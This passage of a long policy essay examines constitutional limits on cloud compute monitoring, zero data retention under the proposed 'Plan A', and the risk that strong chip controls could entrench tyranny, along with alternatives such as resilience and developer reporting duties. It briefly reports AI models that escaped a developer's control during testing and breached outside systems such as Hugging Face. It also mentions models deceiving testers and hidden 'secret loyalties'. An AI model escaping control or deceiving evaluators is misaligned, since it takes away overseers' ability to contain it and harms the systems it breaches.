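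Automation also raises a warrant question when software flags a suspicious training run and an official opens the customer's files before any employee has looked at them. In cases about abuse images, the Ninth and Tenth Circuits have held that this goes beyond the provider's private search and requires a warrant, while the Fifth and Sixth have disagreed. A provider can reduce the legal risk by having its staff review each flagged run, but it then needs its own business reason for the review, which becomes harder to find as the law demands more.

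Even if a court found that the provider was an agent, the search might still be lawful, because some searches don't require a warrant. The Supreme Court has allowed officials to inspect certain closely regulated businesses, such as junkyards that dismantle cars, without one. Lu does not discuss this doctrine, though it could matter a great deal if Congress licensed data centres as Plan A proposes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court declined to extend the doctrine to hotels and struck down a rule that made them show guest registers to the police on demand, with no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A licensing law would probably support inspections of the building and its chips more easily than inspections of a tenant's files.

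### Encryption, outside companies and consent

Under the Constitution, a search occurs when the government violates an expectation of privacy that a person actually holds and that society regards as reasonable. Customers who encrypt their files have plainly shown that they expect privacy. They can also use confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide data even from the cloud operator while a chip processes it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell this service. Microsoft says it builds no backdoors (hidden ways around its own protections) and gives no government its encryption keys.

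It is less certain whether the expectation is reasonable. Some lower courts have compared encrypted files to the contents of a locked or opaque container, which the Fourth Amendment protects. The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected in 2001 that encryption was more like writing in a foreign language, since police who lawfully seize a letter do not search it again by translating it. Kerr's critics answered that encryption keeps people out as a lock does, because a good key is practically impossible to guess, whereas anyone can learn a language.

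Later Supreme Court decisions lend some support to Lu's argument without settling the question. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Court required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone because phones hold so much private information. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it extended protection to phone location records, even though a phone company held them, partly because phones are indispensable to modern life. The analogy to phones is stronger for a person who confides in an AI assistant than for a laboratory that rents 10,000 chips, because the laboratory has chosen an unusual and expensive activity and could have bought its own machines. The laboratory can still point to its encryption as a deliberate act of concealment.

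*Carpenter* was an exception to the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the doctrine's standard example, the Court held that a caller had no protected interest in the numbers he dialled, which the phone company recorded for its own business, and distinguished them from what he said on the call. Courts have since treated internet addresses and the "to" and "from" lines of emails like dialled numbers. By the same reasoning, Lu expects the amendment to protect a customer's encrypted files but not the amount of compute the customer buys or the logs of its use.

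A customer can also give up protection by consenting, and cloud customers agree to long terms of service that few of them read. Courts disagree about whether accepting such terms gives up protection. A federal court in California held that a user of Microsoft's OneDrive storage had consented to searches by accepting terms that let Microsoft open private folders to enforce its rules. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that an internet company's right to look at customers' emails did not remove the customers' expectation of privacy. A New York court found consent only where the terms clearly warned users that the company would help the police.

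The three big cloud companies' terms contain no such warning, so Lu doubts that accepting them amounts to consent. But this protection is fragile because companies can change their terms. A government that wanted access could press them to add the warning, and a court following the New York approach might then find that every customer who accepted the terms had consented.

The amendment also does little to stop officials from acquiring data in other ways. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, wants Congress to close what it calls the data broker loophole, which lets agencies buy information they would otherwise need legal authority to collect. It considers the change more urgent because the government wants to use AI to surveil Americans. EPIC's complaint is about agencies' use of personal data, not chip registers, but it applies to any monitoring scheme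 that leaves readable records in private hands.

### Forced decryption as compelled speech

Cloud providers have their own constitutional argument. The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and a duty to report information compels speech. Courts are tolerant of such duties in commerce. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, provided the duty isn't unjustified or too burdensome. A customer's name, payment details and hours of chip use would almost certainly qualify, but a judgement about whether the customer's model could help a criminal might not, because the provider would have to give an opinion on a question it may not know the answer to.

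A further objection applies when the law orders a provider that cannot read its customers' data to build a tool that can. In 2016 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) obtained an order requiring Apple to write software that would bypass the security of a gunman's iPhone. Apple argued that writing code was a form of speech, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts resolved the issue. Lu agrees with Apple and extends the argument to the cloud. Several courts have treated encryption code as expressive, and companies that sell privacy also express a view about its importance, which building a backdoor would force them to contradict. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Public safety is a compelling interest, but a backdoor into every account is not narrowly tailored when only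 a tiny share of accounts could hold a dangerous model. Determined offenders could also evade it by adding their own encryption or splitting up their work.

This is the weakest part of Lu's case. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew *Bernstein* (1999), the best-known decision that code is speech, and that case concerned a scholar who wanted to publish code, not a company that wanted to avoid writing it. Other scholars argue that code written only to make a machine work is not speech at all. A 1994 federal law already requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap calls, and no court has struck it down as compelled speech. But the law doesn't cover the hardest case, because it doesn't require a phone company to decrypt messages when only the customer holds the key.

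### Usage figures, contents and the 2024 draft rule

Lu reaches roughly the same conclusion under both amendments. The government may require objective information that providers already collect, such as the amount of compute used, the length of a training run and the identity of the customer who paid for it. Demanding customers' content or a provider's opinion about it raises constitutional problems. Steps 1 to 3 are therefore fairly safe, while step 5 is vulnerable to challenge. Step 4 would be fairly safe if the provider classified jobs from its existing logs, but not if it had to open encrypted data.

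The Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024 shows how a duty to report basic customer details can lead providers to examine customers' work. The reports would have contained only the sort of information that banks collect, including the customer's name, address, source of payment and internet addresses. Deciding when to file one was harder, because the duty applied only if a foreign customer's large model had capabilities that could "aid or automate" malicious activity online, which included misinformation and tricking people into revealing passwords. The draft left the method for judging those capabilities to the Secretary of Commerce. As Lu observes, a provider cannot tell what a model might be able to do from the number of chips it uses, so the rule would have pushed providers towards inspecting model inputs and training data.

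Lu nevertheless concludes that the draft would not have made providers government agents, because it required them only to report what they already knew, not to investigate. That limit probably saves the rule in court but makes it less useful. A provider whose customers use confidential computing knows almost nothing about their models, so it would have little to report. If officials responded by ordering the provider to investigate, they would create the search that the draft had avoided. A simple compute threshold would avoid this problem, but it would also catch many harmless models. Lu accepts that what is easy to measure may be a poor guide to what is dangerous, and hopes that techniques for proving facts about a job without revealing its contents will narrow the gap.

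The draft's foreign targets would also have had weaker claims than Lu's general analysis suggests. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen with no substantial ties to the United States when American agents searched his homes in Mexico. Searching a foreigner's files in a Virginia data centre is somewhat different, but a company in Shanghai would still be poorly placed to bring a challenge. American customers would be better placed, even under a treaty, because the Court has said since the 1950s that an international agreement cannot give the government powers that the Constitution forbids. The advance inspections of code and data in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would therefore face the same objections as they would under an ordinary statute.

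### State laws on a right to compute

Some state legislators want more direct protection. In 2025, Montana passed the first "right to compute" law, which requires any state government restriction on owning computing resources, or using them for lawful purposes, to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This is essentially strict scrutiny, the standard that Lu would apply to forced decryption, but it protects computer use even when no speech is involved. The law also regulates AI, by requiring operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to adopt a risk-management policy. Legislators in New Hampshire have proposed adding a similar right to compute to the state constitution.

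Such laws would do little to stop the measures that advocates of strong controls want. A state statute binds the state's agencies and local governments, but valid federal law overrides it, so Congress could create a national chip registry without meeting Montana's standard. Montana's law also applies to restrictions on owning and using computers, which clearly include a ban or a licence requirement but may not include a duty to report. A court that believed extinction was a serious possibility would readily find a compelling interest, and the remaining dispute would be whether the measure was narrow enough.

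### Plan A and the promise of zero data retention

The sharpest privacy objection to Plan A is that officials might no longer have to ask anyone for data, as the constitutional cases assume they must. Devices in the licensed data centres would tap the optical cables, record the traffic in and out, and pass a sample to a separate machine to rerun, to check that chips reserved for inference were not secretly training new models. A critic of the plan points out that this traffic includes users' questions and the answers they receive, in readable form. If most of the economy comes to run on AI, as the planners expect, the taps would record business strategies, product designs and election campaigns as well as private conversations.

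Plan A's main safeguard is zero data retention, a policy of not storing what users send to an AI system or what it answers. Astral Codex Ten presents it as a reason to welcome the plan, which "calls for 'zero data retention' in consumer AIs." The critic replies that the plan strictly limits how much computing can run under the policy, and gives these worldwide caps:

| Type of inference | Cap in H100-equivalents |
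|---|---|
| Consumer use with zero data retention | 100,000 |
| A weaker, "probabilistic" form of the policy | 100 million |
| No zero data retention | 100 billion |

If all three caps were full, the strict promise would cover about a millionth of the computing, and the strict and weaker forms together would cover about a thousandth. In reply to the critique, one of the planners did not dispute the figures but said the plan would still work with a much larger share of inference under zero data retention.

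A millionth of the computing could, however, handle far more than a millionth of the conversations. If a model performs 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each word or fragment of a word, and an H100 serving it manages a tenth of its peak speed, 100,000 H100s could handle roughly 3,000 words a day for each of a billion people. That would cover a lot of ordinary chat, but not AI agents that work for hours on a company's accounts or a campaign's strategy. The critic adds that only comparatively weak models would qualify. The strict promise would thus be least available for the uses in which AI systems have access to the most information.

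The critic's other complaint is that nothing in the plan enforces the promise. Neither government would have much reason to use its kill switch because the other was reading its own citizens' conversations, and each might prefer to read its own. A government could sign the deal, install the taps and later drop zero data retention without affecting anything its rival cared about. The planners reply that any plan could slide into a more authoritarian version, including the plans critics prefer. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that this plan would install the equipment in advance.

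Defenders also say that the plan would change less than it appears to, since the American government can already compel companies to hand over conversations from AI systems on large servers, and companies read some of them without being asked. According to Astral Codex Ten, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities about a user's violent posts, months before that user killed eight people in Canada, but did not contact the police. Critics reply that the government can now demand recorded conversations only when it has good reason to think that they contain evidence of wrongdoing. Officials who wanted to abuse that power would have to lie to a company or a judge, whereas they would not have to persuade anyone if they had direct access to the hardware.

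The loss described in the rejoinder is real, because a company in the middle can refuse, go to court or have nothing to hand over. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible business customers that it will not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. One exception is images that OpenAI's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps so that staff can review and report them as the law requires. The policy also makes some dangers harder to see, since a person seeking help with a weapon might spread the request over many innocent-looking conversations. OpenAI is introducing a system that it says can look for such patterns while remaining compatible with zero data retention. In June 2026, Anthropic instead required businesses using its Claude Fable 5 model to let it keep their conversations for 30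 days. It later announced that companies with zero-retention policies could hold the records on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

Zero data retention governs only what the company stores, so it wouldn't stop someone else's tap from copying the traffic on its way to the chip. Confidential computing could protect against such a tap, because the data stays encrypted until it is inside the protected hardware. Meta now uses it for private conversations with its AI in WhatsApp, according to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), and *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes services whose operators cannot read users' queries or produce them in response to a subpoena. But the same encryption also obstructs inspectors who tap the traffic. Engineers have proposed ways around this conflict. In one design, described in *There is no need for mutually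 trusted chips*, the verifier at first receives only signed codes that commit the operator to its records without revealing them.

Users who distrust all these arrangements can now run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on their own machines. Plan A would stop companies from releasing new open-weight models after 2030. Nobody would search people's computers for old ones, but those would fall further behind each year. Some of the plan's defenders consider this a small loss because few people use the option now. The critic compares it to strong encryption, which protects even people who rarely use it. If enough others use it, doing so arouses no suspicion, and anyone who comes under threat can switch to it. The planner who offered more zero data retention said that Plan A could also work without the ban on open weights.

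Competition might restore some of the lost privacy. If dozens of companies caught up with the leaders, as the AI Futures Project hopes, they would have reason to compete on confidentiality. European governments that processed state secrets on such systems would want strong proof that nobody was eavesdropping. The critic doubts that foreigners would get the same service. For Americans, the Fourth Amendment could supply some of the enforcement that the plan lacks, because a government that did the monitoring itself would struggle to claim that a private company had made the search. Chinese courts cannot strike down legislation, so users there would have to rely on their government's promises.

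## The argument that strong controls could bring lasting tyranny

One objection to strong chip controls is that they might permanently end the ability of courts, voters and foreign rivals to restrain a government. People who raise this objection often agree with Bostrom and Kokotajlo that AI could cause a catastrophe and that preventing one matters more than almost anything else, but they fear that severe controls would replace that catastrophe with another.

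### The "draconian measures" argument

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, by the blogger thedavidsj, begins with the common argument that humanity can either keep the present pace of AI progress and run a very large risk of extinction, or slow down and greatly reduce that risk, losing only some time, which hardly matters on a cosmic scale. Thedavidsj, who played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, answers that whether slowing down is the better choice depends on how governments enforce it.

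His first premise is that whoever controlled the world's compute would hold great power. Part of that power would come from the chips, which nearly every industry can use. The rest would come from strict enforcement, since officials have to learn a good deal about millions of harmless jobs to find one dangerous one. The premise is hard to dispute for measures at steps 4 to 6 of the scale of intrusiveness. It is much weaker for a registry, because an official who knows only that a company owns 50,000 chips has little to threaten it with.

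The second premise is that the people in charge could make their power permanent. He thinks this is more likely during rapid democratic decline, when politicians can more easily abuse a new instrument of control. Almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. But democratic decline also makes it more dangerous to leave chips uncontrolled, because the same politicians could take over a few very powerful AI companies or strike deals with them.

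The last premise is that a permanent tyranny could be worse than no future at all, because it might contain vast suffering and very little liberty. thedavidsj concludes from these premises that a strict compute regime is not obviously safer than the danger it is meant to prevent. He guesses that it would be significantly more dangerous, but he gives no figures for either risk. When a supporter of drastic measures compared them to taking bullets out of the gun in a game of Russian roulette, he replied that they may add bullets instead.

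He does think some export controls and know-your-customer rules are justifiable, which puts him roughly at step 2 of the scale and close to current American law. In his view, stricter controls bring greater drawbacks and risks, so each further step needs its own justification. He therefore objects to the continuous checks and remote switches in Plan A and in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

### Why tyranny can count as an existential catastrophe

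Since the field began, philosophers who study existential risk have treated some political regimes as comparable to extinction. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covered a permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, and he listed a repressive world regime among his examples. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), likewise counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation.

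Both philosophers reason that most of what humanity could achieve lies in the future, perhaps over millions of years. Extinction would prevent all of it, and a regime that nobody could ever remove might prevent most of it, even with billions of people still alive. The case for classing tyranny with extinction therefore depends on the tyranny being permanent. A dictatorship that lasted a century would be monstrous, but later generations could still build something better.

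The classification also depends on what one values. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a talk on how researchers should study these dangers, describes the loss-of-potential definition as essentially transhumanist, meaning that it assumes humanity ought to use technology to go far beyond its present condition. By that definition, a comfortable but stagnant world government would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares mainly about how people's lives go might consider the same world disappointing but much better than extinction. The claim that tyranny could be worse than extinction further assumes that most lives under it would be miserable.

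Bostrom considers "turnkey totalitarianism" a risk that governments might have to accept to prevent devastation, but by his own definition a permanent totalitarian regime would itself be an existential catastrophe. Advocates of monitoring who share his reasons for fearing extinction therefore cannot assume that survival always outweighs the loss of liberty.

### Caplan's estimate and his reasons

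The economist Bryan Caplan (2008) gave a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He acknowledged that the figure involved guesswork. The estimate appears in *The totalitarian threat*, his chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković.

Caplan noted on Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes had not lasted long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Communist rule there ended in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives. Hitler's regime fell to foreign armies in under thirteen years. For Caplan, the key question is whether these regimes were bound to be brief or were merely unlucky. He stresses that a new leader may not share the founder's zeal and that the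 example of free neighbours weakens belief in the regime. A totalitarian state with better surveillance, longer-lived leaders and no outside rivals might avoid both problems. He therefore saw world government as the main political danger.

Caplan reached a conclusion similar to that of the "draconian measures" argument. In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), he warned that "overblown doomsday worries" could be used to justify a world government that then turned totalitarian. He thought twentieth-century history showed that people underrate moderation and inaction. Many countries that did nothing about poverty grew rich anyway, while some that waged "total war" on it starved.

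Caplan's estimate gives the argument less support than it seems to. Spread evenly over a thousand years, 5 per cent is about 1 in 2,000 per decade, and Plan A is meant to last only a decade or two. The estimate also covers every route to totalitarianism, so it doesn't show how much chip controls would add to the risk. A regime that lasted a thousand years would not be permanent, either. Caplan's lesson about inaction comes from problems that countries could survive while they waited. He could apply it to AI because he thought AI was no clear threat to anyone's life, but thedavidsj is less sure of that.

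The danger could be higher now, mainly because of advanced AI. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that a lasting regime would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government. It would then have to eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. No totalitarian state has come close, but AI and new surveillance methods might make this easier. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse orders. If AI systems did that work, a ruler would need far fewer willing people, and the systems wouldn't grow old.

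Chip controls alone would provide none of this, but they become dangerous when combined with capable AI, because a government that rules through AI and can also deny it to everyone else faces much weaker opposition at home and abroad. Scher and colleagues' treaty and Plan A are both exposed to this danger. The treaty would create the more intrusive institution but try to prevent anyone from having superintelligence, while Plan A would regulate more lightly and let AI become powerful enough to replace almost every worker.

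### Whether a race would concentrate power more

Plan A cites the risk of tyranny as one of the reasons for its proposals. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan is meant to spread power across more companies and countries as well as slow research down. Kokotajlo assumes that once AI systems run the economy and the armed forces, whoever controls those systems will hold nearly all the power. He told 80,000 Hours that a secret race would leave a few companies with enormous numbers of superintelligent systems, at least for a while. If those companies were all in one country, that country could destroy its competitors and would have a pressing reason to do so before they caught up.

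On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes what might follow such a race. One company might come to dominate AI as Google dominates search, except that it would collect the wages that had gone to nearly everyone whose work its systems replaced. Its government would then want a say in how the company was run. The company and the most ambitious officials might merge their interests, the government might seize the company, or the company might overthrow the government. Ordinary people would have little influence in any of these cases.

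The planners' remedy begins with publishing research. They predict that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. Kokotajlo admits that several companies could still form an oligarchy of "a dozen CEOs and three presidents", and he sees public research as a check on them too. Outsiders who could examine how a company trained its models would have a better chance of finding a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person. Showing the training only to a government would not be enough, because a president might order the company to make its models loyal to him in a constitutional crisis.

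Publishing AI methods would spread knowledge more reliably than it would spread power. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that under Plan A the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but lock in some of its lead in compute. Governments would also cap total compute and negotiate other countries' shares. When everyone knows the same methods, the size of a company's compute allocation matters more, and under Plan A that size would be partly a political decision. A company with a quarter of the leader's chips might build a comparable model, but it couldn't run nearly as many copies.

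The same problem affects individuals. In the planners' scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and the rest depend on a "citizens' dividend" funded from the growth of AI. People without jobs cannot strike, and a government could threaten to withhold their dividend. Kokotajlo, however, thinks the dividend would spread economic power, and the planners expect mass unemployment without Plan A too, possibly with no dividend.

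Séb Krier, a former UK government official, doubts that the planners understand state power. He argues that governments were responsible for past horrors more often than companies, and that the plan gives the state "the very structures needed for deep repression and control". He thinks the plan's verification system would detect a country breaking the deal but not a government abusing its own people. The planners answer in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the American government already has these powers. They say it can look inside data centres, and that the president can take control of a company under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing private industry, or block a model's release through export controls.

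There is some evidence for this. Astral Codex Ten reports that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back only after the company promised more safeguards. People have to carry out such an order, and the company can challenge it in court, but a switch built into the chips would work quickly and without the company's cooperation.

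The planners also say that the taps on data-centre cables would spread power, by letting the public and foreign governments see what Washington can already see. That is a good answer for training, because the companies would publish their research. It doesn't work for users' conversations, which nobody proposes to publish, so whoever ran the taps would learn things about the public that the public could not learn about them.

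### Plans that serve the people who carry them out

In the discussion that followed Plan A's release, one critic made a more general objection. Any plan that deals with AI risk and also spreads power could be changed to concentrate power in whoever carries it out, with everything else left the same. He argued that the companies and governments in charge would always gain more from the changed version. His example was Plan A without zero data retention, and he asked why China would agree to the original instead. The parties could bargain with each other at everyone else's expense.

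Alexander concedes part of this. He writes on Astral Codex Ten that a "less-idealistic government" could ban open-weight models and never require companies to publish their algorithms. One of the planners replied to the critic that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a group of governments, some of them democratic, would be much less bad than a single world dictator. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by thezvi, quotes another planner, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that similar or worse-executed versions of the plan would still be good, because most of the benefit comes from verification and very strong transparency. Greenblatt's point addresses bad luck and incompetence better than self-interest, because officials who wanted more power would try to remove the transparency first.

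If the critic's argument means that plans to spread power always fail, it wrongly implies that democratic constitutions always fail too. A government under any such constitution could try to cancel elections, but many have held them anyway because courts, soldiers, rival politicians and voters could punish a breach. How well a part of a plan is protected depends on whether someone with leverage would notice a change to it and be harmed by that change. If an American company hid its research, China would lose access to valuable methods and could threaten to leave the deal. Research transparency is therefore better protected than zero data retention, which neither government has much reason to enforce against the other.

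The two governments could still weaken that protection by showing their research to each other and hiding it from everyone else. Each could then verify the deal, but outsiders would no longer be able to check for secret loyalties. The AI Futures Project's scenario illustrates how much would depend on a few leaders. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI models to keep learning on the job, which American regulators consider too dangerous. The public debates it, but the American president and Xi Jinping settle the matter through bargaining and threats. Critics complain that the plan has no agreed procedure for such decisions. The AI Futures Project debated how much structure to propose and says it would welcome a better design.

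The critic who described the neighbouring plans thinks only a complete shutdown could avoid concentrating power. The computer scientist David Krueger, who considers human extinction more likely than not on the present course, favours something similar. In an interview with Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he rejects a "lock it down" policy under which the government watches everything people do on any computer. He calls it dangerous because it concentrates power, and he expects it to fail. He would instead get rid of giant data centres, recent AI chips and factories' ability to make more of those chips, but leave consumer devices alone. With no advanced chips to monitor, officials would have less reason to watch how people use computers.

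Mattila objects that this too would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to intervene. Krueger's policy would at least leave officials with less to control. But it would also make secret chips more valuable. A government that hid 100,000 chips while everyone else gave theirs up would have a much larger advantage than under Plan A, where other countries would have many more. If one great power secretly broke the shutdown, it could therefore gain the monopoly the shutdown was supposed to prevent.

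Critics of a measure have to show that lasting tyranny would be more likely with it than without it, including in a world where companies race, and not just that officials might abuse it. Plan A's defenders have the harder task of showing that the people who run it would not undo the parts that spread power. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that public research alone would not stop a president who wanted to become a dictator, and that he expects power under Plan A to be less concentrated than under the alternatives, but not less than today. His argument is persuasive when the alternative is a secret race. It is weaker when the alternative is a modest programme of registries and customer checks, which would add much less to a government's power but would also do less to stop the race.

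### Halting chips and reading what they process

The power to halt chips is separate from the power to read what they process, and a government could have one without the other. Halting works even on encrypted jobs because it requires no knowledge of their contents, and the victim notices at once. But a government might rarely need to halt anything, because a company that knew its data centre could be shut down would take an official's informal request seriously. Reading can do harm in secret. Officials could use private conversations to identify or blackmail opponents, and a later government could do the same with copies that an earlier one had collected for honest reasons.

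The risk of tyranny depends heavily on how selectively a switch can stop chips. If it could only stop every chip built since the agreement at once, a ruler who used it against domestic opponents would also wreck the national economy. A switch that could stop a single customer's jobs would be much more useful to a tyrant, who could disable an opposition party's AI systems the week before an election. The planners want the switch mainly to undo the growth in compute if the deal collapses, and the less selective switch is enough for that.

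Giving a foreign government the power to shut down AI chips creates a separate danger. China might gain by halting everyone's chips if its economy depended on them less than America's did. One of Plan A's critics observes that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air. No comparable signal would show that an AI project had become dangerous, so a country whose chips stopped might not know whether it was facing enforcement or an attack. Foreign control could also restrain an American president who ruled as a dictator through AI, because he would depend on machines that China could turn off, though China might prefer to make a deal with him.

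These powers call for different safeguards, because requiring several parties to agree before anyone can halt chips would not stop one of them from copying conversations, and encryption would not prevent a shutdown. To protect information, Kokotajlo suggests "privacy-preserving auditing", in which data stays with its owner and a government sends in an AI agent to answer one narrow question, such as whether the owner is a terrorist. The agent then deletes itself. He told 80,000 Hours that officials might use such limits as an excuse to collect more data, but he finds this a weak reason to reject them. The method would protect people from a government that kept to lawful questions, but one that chose its own questions could use the same agent to find out who was organising a protest.

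## Other ways to reduce AI risk, and where monitoring helps or hinders them

Most critics of cable taps and kill switches still want governments to reduce the risks from AI. They would begin with measures that don't intrude on private conversations, and consider harsher ones only if those failed. Fist, Khan and colleagues turn this preference into a set of tests in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Fist and Khan, who work at the American think tank Institute for Progress, are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm. So they want any measure to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, to have few downsides if the danger never appears, and to avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

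Their list still includes surveillance of foreigners. They want American intelligence agencies to spy more on Chinese regulators, AI executives and chip companies, partly to get early warning of a dangerous project. A government that does not monitor its own citizens' chips may depend more on espionage abroad.

### Resilience and defensive acceleration

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, whoever has the technology. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands through chip controls, licences or bans on open-weight models. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly.

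Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation mainly because it is brittle. Many people already know how to build capable models, and the cost of matching any given model keeps falling, so a restricted ability will eventually spread. A society that had relied on restriction might then have few other defences. They would put most defences against misuse at the point of attack. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot determine whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can check the sender and the links.

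Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, worries more about catastrophe but also favours defence. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "defensive accelerationism", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. His examples include air filters and faster vaccines against pandemics, and software mathematically proven to lack certain flaws, none of which requires the government to know what people are computing.

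In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin accepts that the defences may not be ready if superintelligence arrives within a few years. He would first make users, deployers and developers legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would support a heavy-handed measure, a temporary "soft pause" that would cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial-scale AI hardware would run only while it received new signatures each week from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could authorise one company's chips without authorising everyone else's.

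Such a switch would affect too many systems to be used against a single opponent. For the same reason, it could stop a hospital's models along with a dangerous project. Manufacturers would also have to fit the mechanism long before anyone knew whether governments would need it.

Resilience and monitoring can reinforce each other. A slowdown in AI development gives people time to build defences, and good defences make gaps in monitoring less dangerous. If factories could produce a vaccine within weeks, inspectors could miss one small computing cluster with less risk of catastrophe.

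But resilience works better against some dangers than others. Filters and vaccines protect people from particular kinds of attack, whereas a hostile superintelligence could look for a weakness that nobody had thought to fix. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system is near and distrust attempts to estimate the probability of the danger. Speed is a problem even without superintelligence. Fist and colleagues report that AI already exceeds human ability in many aspects of cybersecurity and that its capabilities there double every five months. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that adoption will still be slow, but attackers may adopt new tools faster than hospitals replace old software.

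### Public duties on developers

Reporting duties reveal more about companies than about users. California's SB 53, already in force for the largest developers, requires a company to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the National Law Review, the law also forbids retaliation against employees who report safety risks and requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting them. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. Whistleblowers can reveal things that a sensor on a chip would not record, such as a manager's decision to ignore a failed test.

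These duties depend heavily on the company's honesty. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement to meet opponents' objections, according to a California Assembly analysis. They also raised the revenue threshold for counting as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

A company that regulators already know about can still lose control of its models. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November for allegedly failing to secure and monitor models it was testing during the summer. Bonta said experimental models had escaped the company's control and breached systems including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control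 of models or they gained access to outside networks.

A chip registry would not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI's size and its data centres were already known. Preventing it required someone to watch the models during the tests. AB 1, a bill introduced in California in December, would assign some of that work to outsiders. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), state-assigned evaluators would oversee large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. Officials could therefore stop a project without an off switch in the hardware, but only if the company obeyed.

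Sensors in data centres could support such duties by showing whether a company had left a large training run out of its reports. They could not replace those duties, because power readings may show that training took place but not why the resulting model deceived its testers.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Open-weight models pose a harder conflict between privacy and control. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer cannot see how they use the model, which protects their privacy, but it also cannot add safeguards or take the model back. When the US government temporarily banned Claude Fable, Anthropic could satisfy the government by adding protections on its own servers. Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that this would not work for a model anyone can run. He wrote in July that open models would match Fable within 6 to 12 months if trends held.

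Defenders of open weights compare them to strong encryption, which protects even people who rarely use it. Encryption does this partly because web browsers and messaging services apply it automatically for billions of people, which makes individual users hard to single out. Open weights provide much less of this protection while only a few enthusiasts run their own models, because the police could still single them out.

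The other part is the option of switching to a private model later. A journalist who uses an ordinary chatbot today could do so if the government began to target reporters. That benefit depends on whether good private models remain available, not on how many people use them now. The journalist wouldn't need a powerful computer, because a medium-sized company can run open weights on servers it controls, and several firms sell access to such models with strong privacy protections. The analogy with encryption doesn't extend to the danger, however, because encryption can hide a plot to make a biological weapon but cannot explain how to make one.

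Plan A, which would end the release of new open-weight models after 2030, offers open research as a substitute. Any company with enough compute could then build a comparable model, so no single government could censor them all. Alexander doubts that this would fully replace open weights, because the US government could tell foreign companies to block American users, and he expects they would comply. People could get around the block with a VPN, but mainly those with technical skills would do so, and he notes that these are the same people who can run open weights today.

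He also thinks the choice may disappear for commercial reasons. Training a recent open-weight model costs over $100 million, and if that rose to $10 billion by 2030, few companies would give the model away. This prediction weakens the cases both for and against a ban, because a ban would then prevent few releases.

The dispute depends a good deal on how resilient society is to attacks. One of Plan A's planners conceded that without the ban, terrorists would probably use open models to engineer pandemics eventually, but he added that defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes. If he is right, spending on vaccines and air filters would also allow more freedom to publish models.

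Officials could enforce a ban on releasing new open models without searching private computers, because only a few companies are able to train such models. Monitoring training runs would make the ban easier to enforce. If an open model that had already been released turned out to be dangerous, inspecting data centres could not recall it, and a government determined to suppress it would have to search people's home computers. Banning releases early can therefore reduce the temptation to search homes later, though it would also keep the models from people who would have used them lawfully.

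### Protecting model weights

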